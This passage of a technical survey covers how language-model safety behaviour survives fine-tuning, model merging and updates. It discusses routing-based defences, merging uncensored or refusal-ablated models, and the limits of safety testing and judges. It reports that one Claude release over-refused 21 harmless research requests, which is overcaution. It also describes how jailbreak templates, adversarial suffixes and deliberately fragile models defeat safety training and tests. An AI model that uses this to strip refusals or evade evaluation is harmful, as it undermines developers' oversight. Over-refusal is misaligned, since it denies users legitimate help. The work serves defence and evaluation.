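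Liang and colleagues also tested ordinary safety training, in which every weight can change. It made 99% to 100% of responses harmless across three types of disguise. When the team forced the trained model to use the original model's routing while it read the prompt, the harmless share fell to 54% to 61%. RASA models fell only to 94% to 96% in the same test. Ordinary safety training had therefore achieved much of its effect by sending harmful requests to different experts. A later update could undo much of that training by changing the routes, even if it left every expert's weights alone.

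RASA raised Qwen3-30B's refusal rate on harmless but sensitive-sounding requests from 5% to between 9% and 24%. Ordinary safety training raised it to between 50% and 97%.

### Keeping harmful requests on their old routes

If safety depends on routing, a capability update should disturb the routing of harmful requests as little as possible. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measure the disturbance as a divergence between the old and new routing weights:

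drift(x) = KL(old routing weights on x ‖ new routing weights on x)

They tracked this drift on harmful requests while fine-tuning three MoE models. The drift grew throughout training, even with ordinary Alpaca examples, and models with more drift gave more harmful responses. The correlation was strong, but both quantities tend to rise as training continues, so the correlation alone does not show that drift causes the harm.

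Their defence, SafeMoE, tests the causal claim more directly. It precomputes the old model's routing on 100 harmful instructions, then alternates ordinary fine-tuning with steps that reduce the drift on those instructions. By default it takes one such step per pass over the data, which adds about 2% to the training time. The main experiment used 5,000 examples of a useful task and 500 harmful examples as training data. Llama Guard then labelled the model's responses to a separate set of harmful requests, and the table reports harm as the percentage of responses labelled unsafe.

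| Model and task | Harm before | Harm, ordinary fine-tuning | Harm, SafeMoE | Task score, ordinary | Task score, SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, dialogue summaries | 0 | 62 | 5 | 49.3 | 48.9 |
| OLMoE, database queries | 0 | 64 | 17 | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, dialogue summaries | 3 | 49 | 0 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, database queries | 3 | 37 | 1 | 70.2 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, dialogue summaries | 0 | 70 | 1 | 52.0 | 51.0 |
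| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, database queries | 0 | 72 | 4 | 70.1 | 69.1 |

The test on five larger models, including Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS 20B, was harder, with 500 training examples that were all harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning brought their harm scores to between 67% and 84%, while SafeMoE kept them between 2% and 8%. SafeMoE's penalty covers the whole routing distribution, so the method does not depend on there being a small set of safety experts, and the finding by Marbut and colleagues does not count against it.

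These are large reductions for a small loss in task performance, but they still fall short of noninterference, as seen in OLMoE's 17% on database queries. The penalty reduces drift but doesn't force it to zero, and it applies only to the last token of each of 100 instructions. The experts can also change, so even a harmful request that follows exactly its old route may get a different response.

Preserving the old routes also preserves their weaknesses. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B with the method of Kim and colleagues, only 8% to 13% of its responses to disguised harmful requests were harmless, compared with 4% to 9% for the original model.

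### Making the separation exact

The router example suggests what an exact design would need. Call the existing shared layers, experts and router the old path. For every prompt in the safety domain, the system would have to meet these conditions:

- No update changes any weight in the old path.
- New experts get a weight of exactly zero, and the router divides the total among the old experts only.
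- The component that decides when to exclude the new experts, here called the gate, is frozen too, and reads nothing that an update can change.

Every layer then gives the same output as before, by the layer-by-layer argument used for null-space projection. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 3, excluding the chemistry expert raises the safety expert's weight from 24% back to 73%. This keeps behaviour identical for any future dataset, without a test or a penalty.

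The exclusion has to last for the whole conversation. If the gate decided token by token, the chemistry expert could process an early word in the prompt, and attention would carry the result to later tokens that use only the old experts. A standard router doesn't meet the second condition either. Its formula never gives an expert a weight of exactly zero, and keeping only the top k experts excludes a new one only when enough old experts outscore it.

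Freezing the shared layers would prevent most of the gain from updates like the tool-use training in BAR. A developer could avoid this by keeping two copies of the shared layers, a frozen one for the old path and a trainable one for everything else. FlexOlmo's published sizes allow a rough estimate of the extra memory needed. Going from one expert to eight takes the model from 7 to 37 billion weights, so each expert has about 4.3 billion and the shared layers about 3 billion. BAR builds on the same 7-billion-weight architecture, so its five-expert model should have about 24 billion. A second copy of the shared layers would add roughly an eighth to that. Memory therefore does not look like the main obstacle, but nobody in these studies has built such a system, so its performance is unknown.

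The larger drawback is that the model cannot use its new skills on prompts that the gate sends down the old path. If the gate classifies a student's question about cleaning products as dangerous, the student gets the old model's answer, no matter how much chemistry the new experts have learned.

As with progressive networks, the guarantee does not cover harmful requests that the gate sends to the new path. Suppose that the old path complies with 1% of harmful requests and the new one with 30%, and that the gate sends 98% of harmful requests to the old path. The system then complies with 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 1.6%, of harmful requests. If the gate sends only 80% to the old path, the figure is 6.8%.

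## Merging separately trained models

Merging adds the changes from several training runs into one set of weights that every prompt passes through, whereas modular designs keep each new skill in its own weights. Merging needs no training data. According to *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026), public model hubs now host tens of thousands of merged models.

### Adding task vectors

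Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced the usual way of describing a merge in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). The task vector of a fine-tuned model is its weights minus the weights it started from:

τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀

Subtracting a task vector from θ₀ can remove a behaviour, such as toxic writing, and adding several can combine skills. In this notation, the merge of two fine-tuned models described earlier is θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂. Setting both coefficients to 1 adds the updates in full, and setting both to ½ averages the two models.

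Two updates that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, both initially 0, and complies with a harmful request when their product exceeds 0.5. A maths update raises u to 1, and a coding update raises v to 1. Either update alone leaves the product at 0, but adding both to the original model raises it to 1, so the merged model complies.

| Model | u | v | Product | Harmful request |
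|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuses |
| Maths update only | 1 | 0 | 0 | Refuses |
| Coding update only | 0 | 1 | 0 | Refuses |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Refuses |
| Sum of the two | 1 | 1 | 1 | Complies |

A developer who tested the two fine-tuned models separately would find that neither had changed on this request. The task vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are also perpendicular, so keeping updates perpendicular does not prevent the problem.

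### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, defined the property that a merge needs in order to avoid such effects. Each task t has a task vector τₜ and a set of inputs Dₜ, and the sets do not overlap. A model has weight disentanglement if, for all coefficients in a given range,

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) when x is in Dₜ
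f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀) when x is in none of the sets

Here f(x; θ) is the model's output on x. Each task vector therefore changes the output only on its own task's inputs.

This is noninterference restricted to named sets of inputs. Suppose one task vector comes from safety training and its set is the safety domain S, while the other vectors add skills. The first line then requires the merged model to respond to every prompt in S as if the developer had left out the other vectors, just as Goguen and Meseguer's purge leaves out Alice's commands. If θ₀ is already a safe chat model, no safety vector is needed. The second line then requires the merged model to behave exactly as θ₀ does on S, provided S lies outside the sets for the new skills.

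The property holds for a particular list of task vectors, not for every dataset, so a new vector needs a new check. The sets must also be separate, which rules out the chemistry questions that belong to both safety and capability. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) proves that if two models are a distance Δ apart, any merged model is at least Δ/2 from one of them. This limit resembles the earlier one for conflicting targets.

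### Why linear models help

Weight disentanglement is easier to satisfy in a model whose output is linear in its weights. Let g(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, measured at θ₀. In a linear model,

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀) + α₁ g(x)·τ₁ + α₂ g(x)·τ₂

The formula has no term that multiplies τ₁ by τ₂, so if neither vector alone changes the response to a prompt, their sum cannot change it either. In the example with u and v, the linear approximation at (0, 0) is zero everywhere, so the approximated model refuses however the developer merges the updates.

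Linearity doesn't stop a single task vector from affecting the wrong prompts, as the arithmetic update did in the superposition example, where the score was linear. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, give the exact size of this effect. Adding α₂τ₂ to a linear model changes its output on x by a squared distance of

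α₂² ‖J(x)τ₂‖²

where J(x) is the matrix of gradients, one row for each output. The change is zero only if J(x)τ₂ = 0, and weight disentanglement requires this for every x in the other task's set. Nothing in ordinary training enforces it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove that it is enough if the model can build each task from patterns that vanish outside that task's inputs. They found signs of such patterns in CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

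### How far real models satisfy it

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned versions of CLIP on eight image tasks, such as recognising cars, digits and traffic signs, and added the task vectors. With a small version of CLIP, the merged model kept on average 76.5% of the separate models' accuracy on their own tasks. This rose to 85.4% when they trained and ran a linearised model. A larger version kept 88.8% without linearisation and 93.5% with it.

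Merging rarely changed the predicted label when the coefficients were small, but often did when they were above 1. The example with u and v behaves similarly, because scaling both updates by α makes the product α², which stays below 0.5 until α exceeds about 0.71. When training started from random weights instead of a pretrained model, merged accuracy was no better than chance, so weight disentanglement seems to develop during pretraining.

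Later methods improve the averages by adding a penalty during fine-tuning. Porrello and colleagues penalise an approximation of the formula above, because the exact version needs a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has weights. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove that a nearly linear model is disentangled if different tasks use entirely separate internal features, but add that this condition "rarely holds for a pre-trained model". Their penalty, OrthoReg, pushes the columns of each weight update to be perpendicular. It raised the larger CLIP model's merged accuracy from 84.1% to 88.2%, matching the separate models' average, which they interpret as a near-total absence of interference. Equal average accuracy doesn't establish this, because the merged model can get different images wrong than the separate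 models do and still have the same score.

Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, proves an actual bound, though on average loss instead of individual outputs. Suppose a developer adds a capability vector τ in full to a safety-trained model. The safety loss then rises by at most

½ τᵀHτ + ε‖τ‖ + (ρ/6)‖τ‖³

H describes the curvature of the safety loss at the safety-trained weights, ε limits the size of the loss's gradient there, and ρ limits how fast the curvature changes. The first term resembles the score that Springer and colleagues used to predict damage from fine-tuning. The bound is a guarantee if the constants are known, but nobody can compute ε and ρ exactly for a real model. In a small transformer experiment, the first term predicted the damage from merging no better than the length of the displacement.

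For language models, the most direct measurements come from Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models separately on maths, code and safety data, then compared each merged model's next-token probabilities with a prediction that added the separate effects of the two task vectors. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on code prompts, the gap was about 2.5% of the merged model's shift from the original when code was merged with maths, and 8.5% when code was merged with safety. On maths prompts, the gap was nearly the same for both pairs.

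The difference between the pairs also depended on the prompt format. On a set of public code prompts, it was 6.9 percentage points. It fell to 0.3 when Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts in the template they had used for fine-tuning, and rose to 12.5 in a chat template they had not used to train the adapters. A developer who tests a merge only in its training format could therefore miss the interaction. The measure also covers only combined effects like the one in the example with u and v, so it would miss a code vector that weakened refusals directly but whose effect simply added to those of the others.

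### Merging a chat model with a specialist

Hasan Hammoud and colleagues showed in 2024 that merging an unsafe model with safe ones can make the result unsafe. Ma and colleagues tested this more systematically with 120 merges. They combined three chat models with either a maths adapter or an "uncensored" version of the same chat model, using four merging methods and five coefficients. They tested the results on 400 harmful requests and counted a response as unsafe only if two classifiers both labelled it unsafe.

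Before merging, the attack success rate was 20% for Qwen2.5-7B, 17% for Llama-3.1-8B and 48% for Mistral-7B. Merging in the maths adapter lowered the rate to as little as 9% for Qwen and 7% for Llama, but much of that fall was a scoring artefact involving copyrighted text, so it is not good evidence that merging made the models safer. Merging in the uncensored donor raised the rate to as much as 61% for Qwen and 54% for Llama. Mistral ended between 51% and 65% with either donor. The four merging methods gave almost the same results, so the choice of models mattered much more than the choice of method.

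Testing with plain requests also failed to reveal weaknesses that the merged models had inherited. When Ma and colleagues added standard jailbreak templates, Qwen's maths merges complied with 66% to 76% of requests and Llama's with 22% to 24%. Gemma-2-9B merged with a maths adapter complied with 2% of plain requests but 60% of those using the templates. The unmerged Gemma had complied with 64% of the templated requests, so the merge had not caused the problem.

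Merging can preserve one safety behaviour and destroy another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the small model Gemma-3-1B to refuse jailbreaks and another to rate how harmful a medical prompt is. The first refused 88.0% of jailbreaks, and four kinds of merge kept this between 81% and 85%. The second rated 77.0% of prompts correctly, but no merged model exceeded 12.9%. The two task vectors (the weight changes from training) were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, but the refusal vector was four to five times as long in every layer. Each merge gave both models a weight of ½, so part of the loss may come from shrinking the rating vector rather than from interference by the refusal vector.

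Differences are larger when a merge includes a model with little safety training or a great deal of it. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged two chat models back towards their own pretrained versions, and the chat models' scores on a toxicity test fell to about the pretrained level. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026), a strongly aligned retrieval adapter completely removed a model's misalignment, even in a 10% mixture. In the BAR experiments by Morrison and colleagues, two merging baselines scored 78.5 and 9.1 on safety, compared with 94.0 for the modular model.

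### Safety-aware merging

Several methods try to preserve refusals by changing the task vector before adding it. Ma and colleagues propose SubSafe-Merge, which projects the vector away from a safety subspace. They estimate this subspace by comparing a chat model with a public copy whose refusal direction has been removed. The table shows their results from merging such a copy into each chat model. "Attacked" means that a search algorithm added a suffix designed to break refusals.

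| Attack success rate (%) | Chat model | Ordinary merge | SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain requests | 20 | 46 | 18 |
| Qwen, attacked | 48 | 54 | 36 |
| Llama, plain requests | 17 | 31 | 18 |
| Llama, attacked | 22 | 34 | 16 |
| Mistral, plain requests | 48 | 59 | 48 |
| Mistral, attacked | 50 | 68 | 66 |

Arithmetic scores stayed within two points of the ordinary merge. However, the test was favourable because 99% of the donor's task vector, by squared size, lay in the subspace that the method removes. Another uncensored donor, whose makers had fine-tuned it to stop refusing, had an overlap of only 0.001, about the same as a harmless maths adapter. Merging this donor into Qwen raised the attack success rate on plain requests from 20% to 47%, and SubSafe-Merge lowered it only to 45%. The method therefore reverses one kind of damage and offers no guarantee against others. SafeMERGE,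 which selects whole layers instead of directions, performed about as well as SubSafe-Merge in the same team's comparison.

EnchTable works the other way round, by adding a safety vector to a model that has already learned its new skill. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, first fine-tune an aligned model on harmful answers, using a linear approximation of the model to limit side effects. The safety vector Δ is the aligned model's weights minus the harmful model's. They then add it to each layer i of the specialist model:

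new weights = specialist's weights + α exp(−sᵢ) Δᵢ

By default, the factor α scales the safety vector to one tenth the length of the specialist's task vector. The score sᵢ measures how much the leading directions of the two vectors overlap in layer i, and layers with more overlap receive less of the safety vector.

The table compares EnchTable, applied to the attention layers, with RESTA, an earlier method that also adds a safety vector. "Unsafe" is the average share of unsafe responses on four sets of harmful questions, and "skill" is average accuracy on tests of code, maths or medicine.

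| Specialist model | Unsafe, before (%) | Unsafe, RESTA | Unsafe, EnchTable | Skill, before (%) | Skill, RESTA | Skill, EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, code | 80.2 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 67.4 | 61.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, maths | 47.1 | 4.2 | 0.9 | 59.7 | 44.3 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, medicine | 8.3 | 23.3 | 0.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 32.4 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 68.3 | 66.2 | 72.6 |
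| Mistral-7B, code | 64.8 | 64.5 | 15.0 | 40.6 | 40.6 | 43.6 |

For comparison, Meta's own chat version of Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to 3.0% of the questions. EnchTable brought all three Llama specialists below that rate but lowered their skill scores by two to four points. Adding a safety vector can also make a model less safe, as RESTA's did with the medical model.

These large average improvements don't show that any particular refusal survived. Wu and colleagues designed EnchTable partly for specialist models built on pretrained models that never had safety training, so those specialists have no old refusals to keep. The code and maths models still gave unsafe responses to 25% to 45% of prompts that misrepresented their purpose, down from over 80%.

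The method also depends on careful tuning. The code model's unsafe rate was below the chat model's only when the safety vector's length was about 10% to 14% of the task vector's, and the rate started rising again above about 12%. The unsafe rate was 80.6% without the scaling step and 63.7% without the linear approximation.

Wu and colleagues state the goal as a constraint that the average safety loss must stay below a limit ε. That would be a bounded average failure rate, the weakest of the five requirements for an update. But the algorithm computes the new weights from the old ones and a preset scale without ever checking the constraint, so a developer has to test a merged model to find out whether it meets the constraint.

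## What testing an updated model can establish

Tests can provide strong evidence that an updated model still behaves safely on prompts like those tested. But no amount of testing on the current model can guarantee that the next update will preserve this behaviour.

### What a clean result means

Suppose an updated model gives no harmful response in 299 independent tests. If it failed on 1% of prompts, the chance of this result would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1% on prompts drawn in the same way. More generally, a model with failure rate p passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

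*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to safety benchmarks, including AdvBench, a commonly used set of 520 harmful requests.

| True failure rate | Clean tests needed to rule it out with 95% confidence | Chance that 520 tests find no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |

A test on AdvBench with no failures puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. That may be enough for a small product, but a widely used model needs a much lower rate. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Thinking avoided violations 99.9441% of the time on internal safety tests, and *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) points out that this still means over 500 failures per million queries.

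The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but benchmarks often contain many rewordings of the same request. If prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction divides the number of tests by 1.9, making the 520 prompts equivalent to about 274 independent ones.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that limits of this kind are correct only up to the chosen confidence level. This matters if a developer keeps retraining until a version passes the test. Suppose every version fails on 1% of prompts. Each has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 prompts, so after 14 attempts there is about a 50% chance that at least one has passed. The developer can avoid this by testing the chosen version again on new prompts.

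A clean result also limits only the average failure rate, but the no-loss requirement applies to every prompt in the safety domain. If a model complies with a particular harmful request 10% of the time, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the failure. The tester needs 29 responses to that request to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Sampling each of 500 prompts that many times takes 14,500 responses. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of prompts.

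### Comparing the old and new models

Showing that an update has changed the failure rate takes more data than putting an upper bound on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 1% and 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per model. Giving both models the same prompts can help, because the tester can then count the prompts on which the models differ.

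*RefusalBench* (2026) compares three releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 141 biology prompts, with five responses to each. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 had the same majority verdict, to refuse or to answer, on every prompt. If the prompts were a random sample, this would limit the share of changed verdicts to about 2.1%. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had answered, including 21 harmless research requests, and answered none that version 4.6 had refused. On these prompts, the update to 4.7 meets the no-loss requirement but not the requirement of identical behaviour. Majority verdicts can also hide a change, because a model that refuses five times out of five before an update and three times out of five afterwards gets the same verdict.

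Testers would save work if they could predict which prompts an update will affect. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* looked for signals that would predict this on multiple-choice and maths questions, and found none that worked in every setting.

### Estimating rare failures

Token probabilities from the original and updated models can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, as Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) show in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. The model failed when it wrote an ordinary comparison, which can leak part of the secret. In 2,000 runs each, the original and fine-tuned models typically produced no failures, so it was impossible to tell from those runs whether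 training had helped. Counting failures directly took a few hundred thousand runs to settle the question.

Their method, ALE, exaggerates the difference between the two models until failures become common. For each possible next token u, it computes

log p_α(u) = log p_old(u) + α[log p_old(u) − log p_new(u)] − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the new model, 0 gives the old one, and positive values move further from the new one. The team measures the failure rate at one positive value of α. From the token probabilities of those failures, it calculates how fast the logarithm of the rate changes with α, then extends a straight line back to the two real models.

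With about 1,000 labelled responses per batch, 37 of 41 ALE estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. One estimate was only about an eighth of the counted rate. ALE estimates the failure rate but doesn't guarantee a limit on it, because the true relationship may not be a straight line.

Reichherzer and colleagues mainly studied training that makes failures rarer, but a capability update may make them more common. In that case, the tester would exaggerate the update instead of reversing it, as the team did with versions trained towards failure. The method works only if the update affects the failure being tested. The evidence so far comes only from short pieces of code written by one model.

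### Prompts that the test leaves out

These figures apply only to the distribution from which the tester drew the prompts. Suppose one unusual phrasing always makes the model comply, and it appears in one in 100,000 prompts from that distribution. A set of 299 prompts has about a 0.3% chance of including it. An attacker who discovers the phrasing can use it every time and always succeed, even if the overall failure rate in the test is tiny.

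Ordinary users may also send prompts unlike those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries were a sample of ordinary traffic, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

Red-teaming, the practice of hiring people to attack the model, provides different evidence. If an expert sends 100 prompts, choosing each after seeing the last response, they count as one trial. The evidence from a failed attack depends on how often the same effort would succeed against safe and unsafe models. Suppose it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failure then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the rate for safe models were 85% instead, five independent failures would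 divide the odds by only about 7.6. Kaur therefore recommends trying the attack on a model already known to be unsafe and estimating how often it succeeds against acceptable models.

An adaptive attacker may still miss a failure that depends on a rare context. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves limits on both fixed and adaptive tests when the context that triggers unsafe behaviour seldom occurs during evaluation. These limits apply to black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The paper also shows that inspecting a model's internal workings can avoid these limits.

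### Gaps between the tested inputs

A fixed set of tests can miss a failure even when the inputs are spread evenly over the whole region of interest. Uddin and colleagues demonstrate this with small networks whose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. They constructed an edit that appeared to remove a skill throughout a region. Tests at 40,401 grid points and 300 random inputs found no trace of the skill, but it remained in a band 0.0006 wide, between grid points 0.002 apart. A program that analyzes the whole region at once found an input in that band.

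The general proof uses three ReLU units to create such a band. For an input x, they can add a spike of the form

β[ReLU(x − c + w) − 2 ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w)]

which is zero except within a distance w of c, where it rises to a height of βw. Suppose a tester with a fixed procedure approves a network that has truly lost the skill. The procedure uses finitely many inputs, so there is a gap between them where the spike will fit. The altered network gives the same answer to every test, so the tester must approve it too, even though the spike has restored the skill inside the gap. Choosing later inputs on the basis of earlier answers does not help, because the answers are identical.

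Uddin and colleagues conclude that no finite deterministic black-box test can certify that a skill is absent throughout a continuous region. Ordinary training can produce models that keep a skill but pass tests for its absence. Of 160 trained models with four or five inputs, three passed tests on a full grid and 1,000 random inputs, as well as checks on another skill, but a solver showed that they still had the skill that was supposed to have been removed. With 95% confidence, the regions where the skill remained made up less than 1.5 millionths of the input space.

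The proposition doesn't cover random testing or inspection of the weights. If a pocket takes up a fraction δ of the region, m random inputs all miss it with probability (1 − δ)ᵐ, so random testing can make a large pocket unlikely but cannot rule out every pocket. For example, 1,000 random inputs have a 99.85% chance of missing a pocket that occupies 1.5 millionths of the region. Inspecting the weights can give certainty, and Uddin and colleagues use it to certify small networks.

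Unlike these networks, language models receive tokens, so there are only finitely many prompts of a given length. Testing them all is still impossible in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. A very small pocket may rarely affect ordinary users, but it could matter to an attacker who searches for it.

### When the measurement is wrong

The sampling calculations also assume that the tester can recognise a harmful response. Testers usually leave this to another model, which makes mistakes. Let θ be the true share of harmful responses, q₁ the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and q₀ the share of harmless ones that it passes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general formula for what the judge will report:

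flagged share = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) rearranges this to correct the result:

θ = (flagged share + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose 1% of responses are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful responses and passes 95% of harmless ones. It will flag about 5.9% of all responses, and correcting for its error rates recovers the true 1%. Now suppose an update changes the model's style, so that the judge passes only 80% of harmless responses. The flagged share rises to 20.7%. If the tester uses the old error rates, the corrected estimate is 18.5%, although the true rate is still 1%. The tester therefore needs human labels for responses from the updated model.

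Finding no flagged responses is also weaker evidence of safety if the judge misses some harmful ones. If the judge catches only half of them, 299 tests without a flag bound the true failure rate at about 2% instead of 1%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to harmful requests, many of them altered by attacks. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard because it contained only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. Judges probably do better on plain refusals, but their accuracy on those is weak evidence of their accuracy on unusual outputs.

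Fine-tuning can produce such outputs without any attack. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on 1,840 safety questions. After Qwen-4B was trained on multiple-choice science questions, its accuracy on that task rose from 78% to 87%, while the share of its safety responses that Llama Guard flagged rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Models trained on this dataset often gave the single-letter answers described earlier, so the increase in flagged responses may overstate the loss of safety.

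In one example, a user asked how to destroy evidence of a murder. The original Llama-8B first refused but then gave some tips. After training on true-or-false questions, it answered only "FALSE". Llama Guard marked both responses unsafe, although the second gave the user no help. In another example, Llama Guard flagged an empty reply. Answers like these may meet the no-loss requirement, but the model has lost its ability to explain a refusal or offer an alternative.

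Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of coherence with every safety score. They use GPT-2 to calculate perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. They also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the new task. They choose training settings by task performance, which also helps because developers learn little from safety-testing a version that nobody would release.

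Even when a model's responses are coherent, different safety measures can support conflicting conclusions. During Alpaca training, Llama-1B's harmfulness score fell between the first and fifth passes over the data, while its compliance with unsafe requests rose overall. A model can comply without giving much harmful information, so a tester has to decide which measure to use when judging whether safety was lost.

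### Testing before the next update

A tester who had a perfect judge and could try every possible prompt would know exactly how the current model behaves, but not how it would respond to further training. As the two-weight example showed, models with identical outputs can respond differently to the same gradient step. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that, for this reason, no black-box test before an update can certify behaviour afterwards, even with unlimited queries.

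The paper also compares ordinary chat models with versions deliberately made fragile. For AdvBench requests, the table shows the percentage of responses that Llama Guard classified as safe before and after one gradient step on harmless data.

| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After school arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Fragile Llama-3.2-3B | 95.4 | 9.4 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
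| Mistral-7B | 85.2 | 85.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Fragile Mistral-7B | 94.8 | 23.2 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

Before the step, the fragile Mistral model looked safer than the ordinary one, so a developer choosing between them by test score would have picked the wrong model. Arithmetic data damaged the fragile models much less than the instruction data did, so a trial update with one kind of data may not show what another kind will do.

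*Hair-Trigger Alignment* does not claim that such extreme fragility is common in normal training, and the ordinary models in the table changed much less. The fragile models' outputs were also not identical to those of the ordinary models, so a thorough enough test might have distinguished them. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on testing the old model, but it does not show that a typical update will do harm.

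The survey by Cao and colleagues showed that even an ordinary update can turn out differently with another random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that repeated tests of one unchanged model also gave different scores, which generally varied more after fine-tuning than before.

A developer with access to the weights could apply trial updates to copies of the model and test each copy. The rule of three would then apply to updates instead of prompts. If 59 independent trial updates all preserved safety behaviour, the developer could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of similar updates would damage it. This would take 59 training runs, each followed by a safety test, and the result would not cover updates that use a new kind of training data. Inspecting the weights could reveal more than these tests,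 because models with identical outputs can have different weights.

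## Proving that an update preserves behaviour

A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, so it can rule out failures that testing would miss. Researchers have proved two kinds of statement about changes to a network. Some proofs cover a region of weights and show that any update that stays inside it meets a requirement, whatever data produced the update. Others cover a region of inputs and show that one finished network behaves as required on all of them. Both kinds of proof work on small networks but not yet on a full language model.

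### Certifying a region of weights

To guarantee their limit on the average failure rate for every dataset, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a locally invariant domain, which is a connected region of weight space that contains the current weights θ and in which every setting of the weights provably meets the limit. In symbols, the region T must satisfy

E[ φ(θ′, x, y) ] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

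where φ measures failure on an input x with correct label y.

Suppose a toy model has two weights, both equal to 1, and refuses a harmful request when their product is at least 0.5. If each weight may range from 0.75 to 1.25, the smallest possible product is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, so the model refuses for every pair of weights in this box. A capability update then moves the weights to (0.4, 1.1). The product is 0.44, and the model would comply. The developer therefore moves each weight to the nearest permitted value, which gives (0.75, 1.1) and a product of about 0.83. This step is called projection, and for a box it only requires clamping each weight to its range.

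The argument depends only on where the weights end up, so it holds for any data and any training method. It also holds over many updates, as long as the developer clamps the weights after each one. A model that is unusually sensitive to its next training step poses no special danger, because the clamped result is still in the box. But a box also excludes harmless updates. A model with weights (0.5, 2), whose product is 1, would refuse, but the developer would have to clamp its weights anyway.

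### Interval bound propagation

Nobody can check every setting in a box for a real network, so interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for each number in the network, one layer at a time. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, their product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. To bound a sum, the method adds the lower limits together and the upper limits together. For an activation function that never falls as its input rises, such as ReLU, it applies the function to each limit to get the new limits.

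At the output, the method compares the lowest possible score for the correct label with the highest possible score for every other label. If the correct label's score is still higher, every setting in the box classifies that example correctly. The calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network once.

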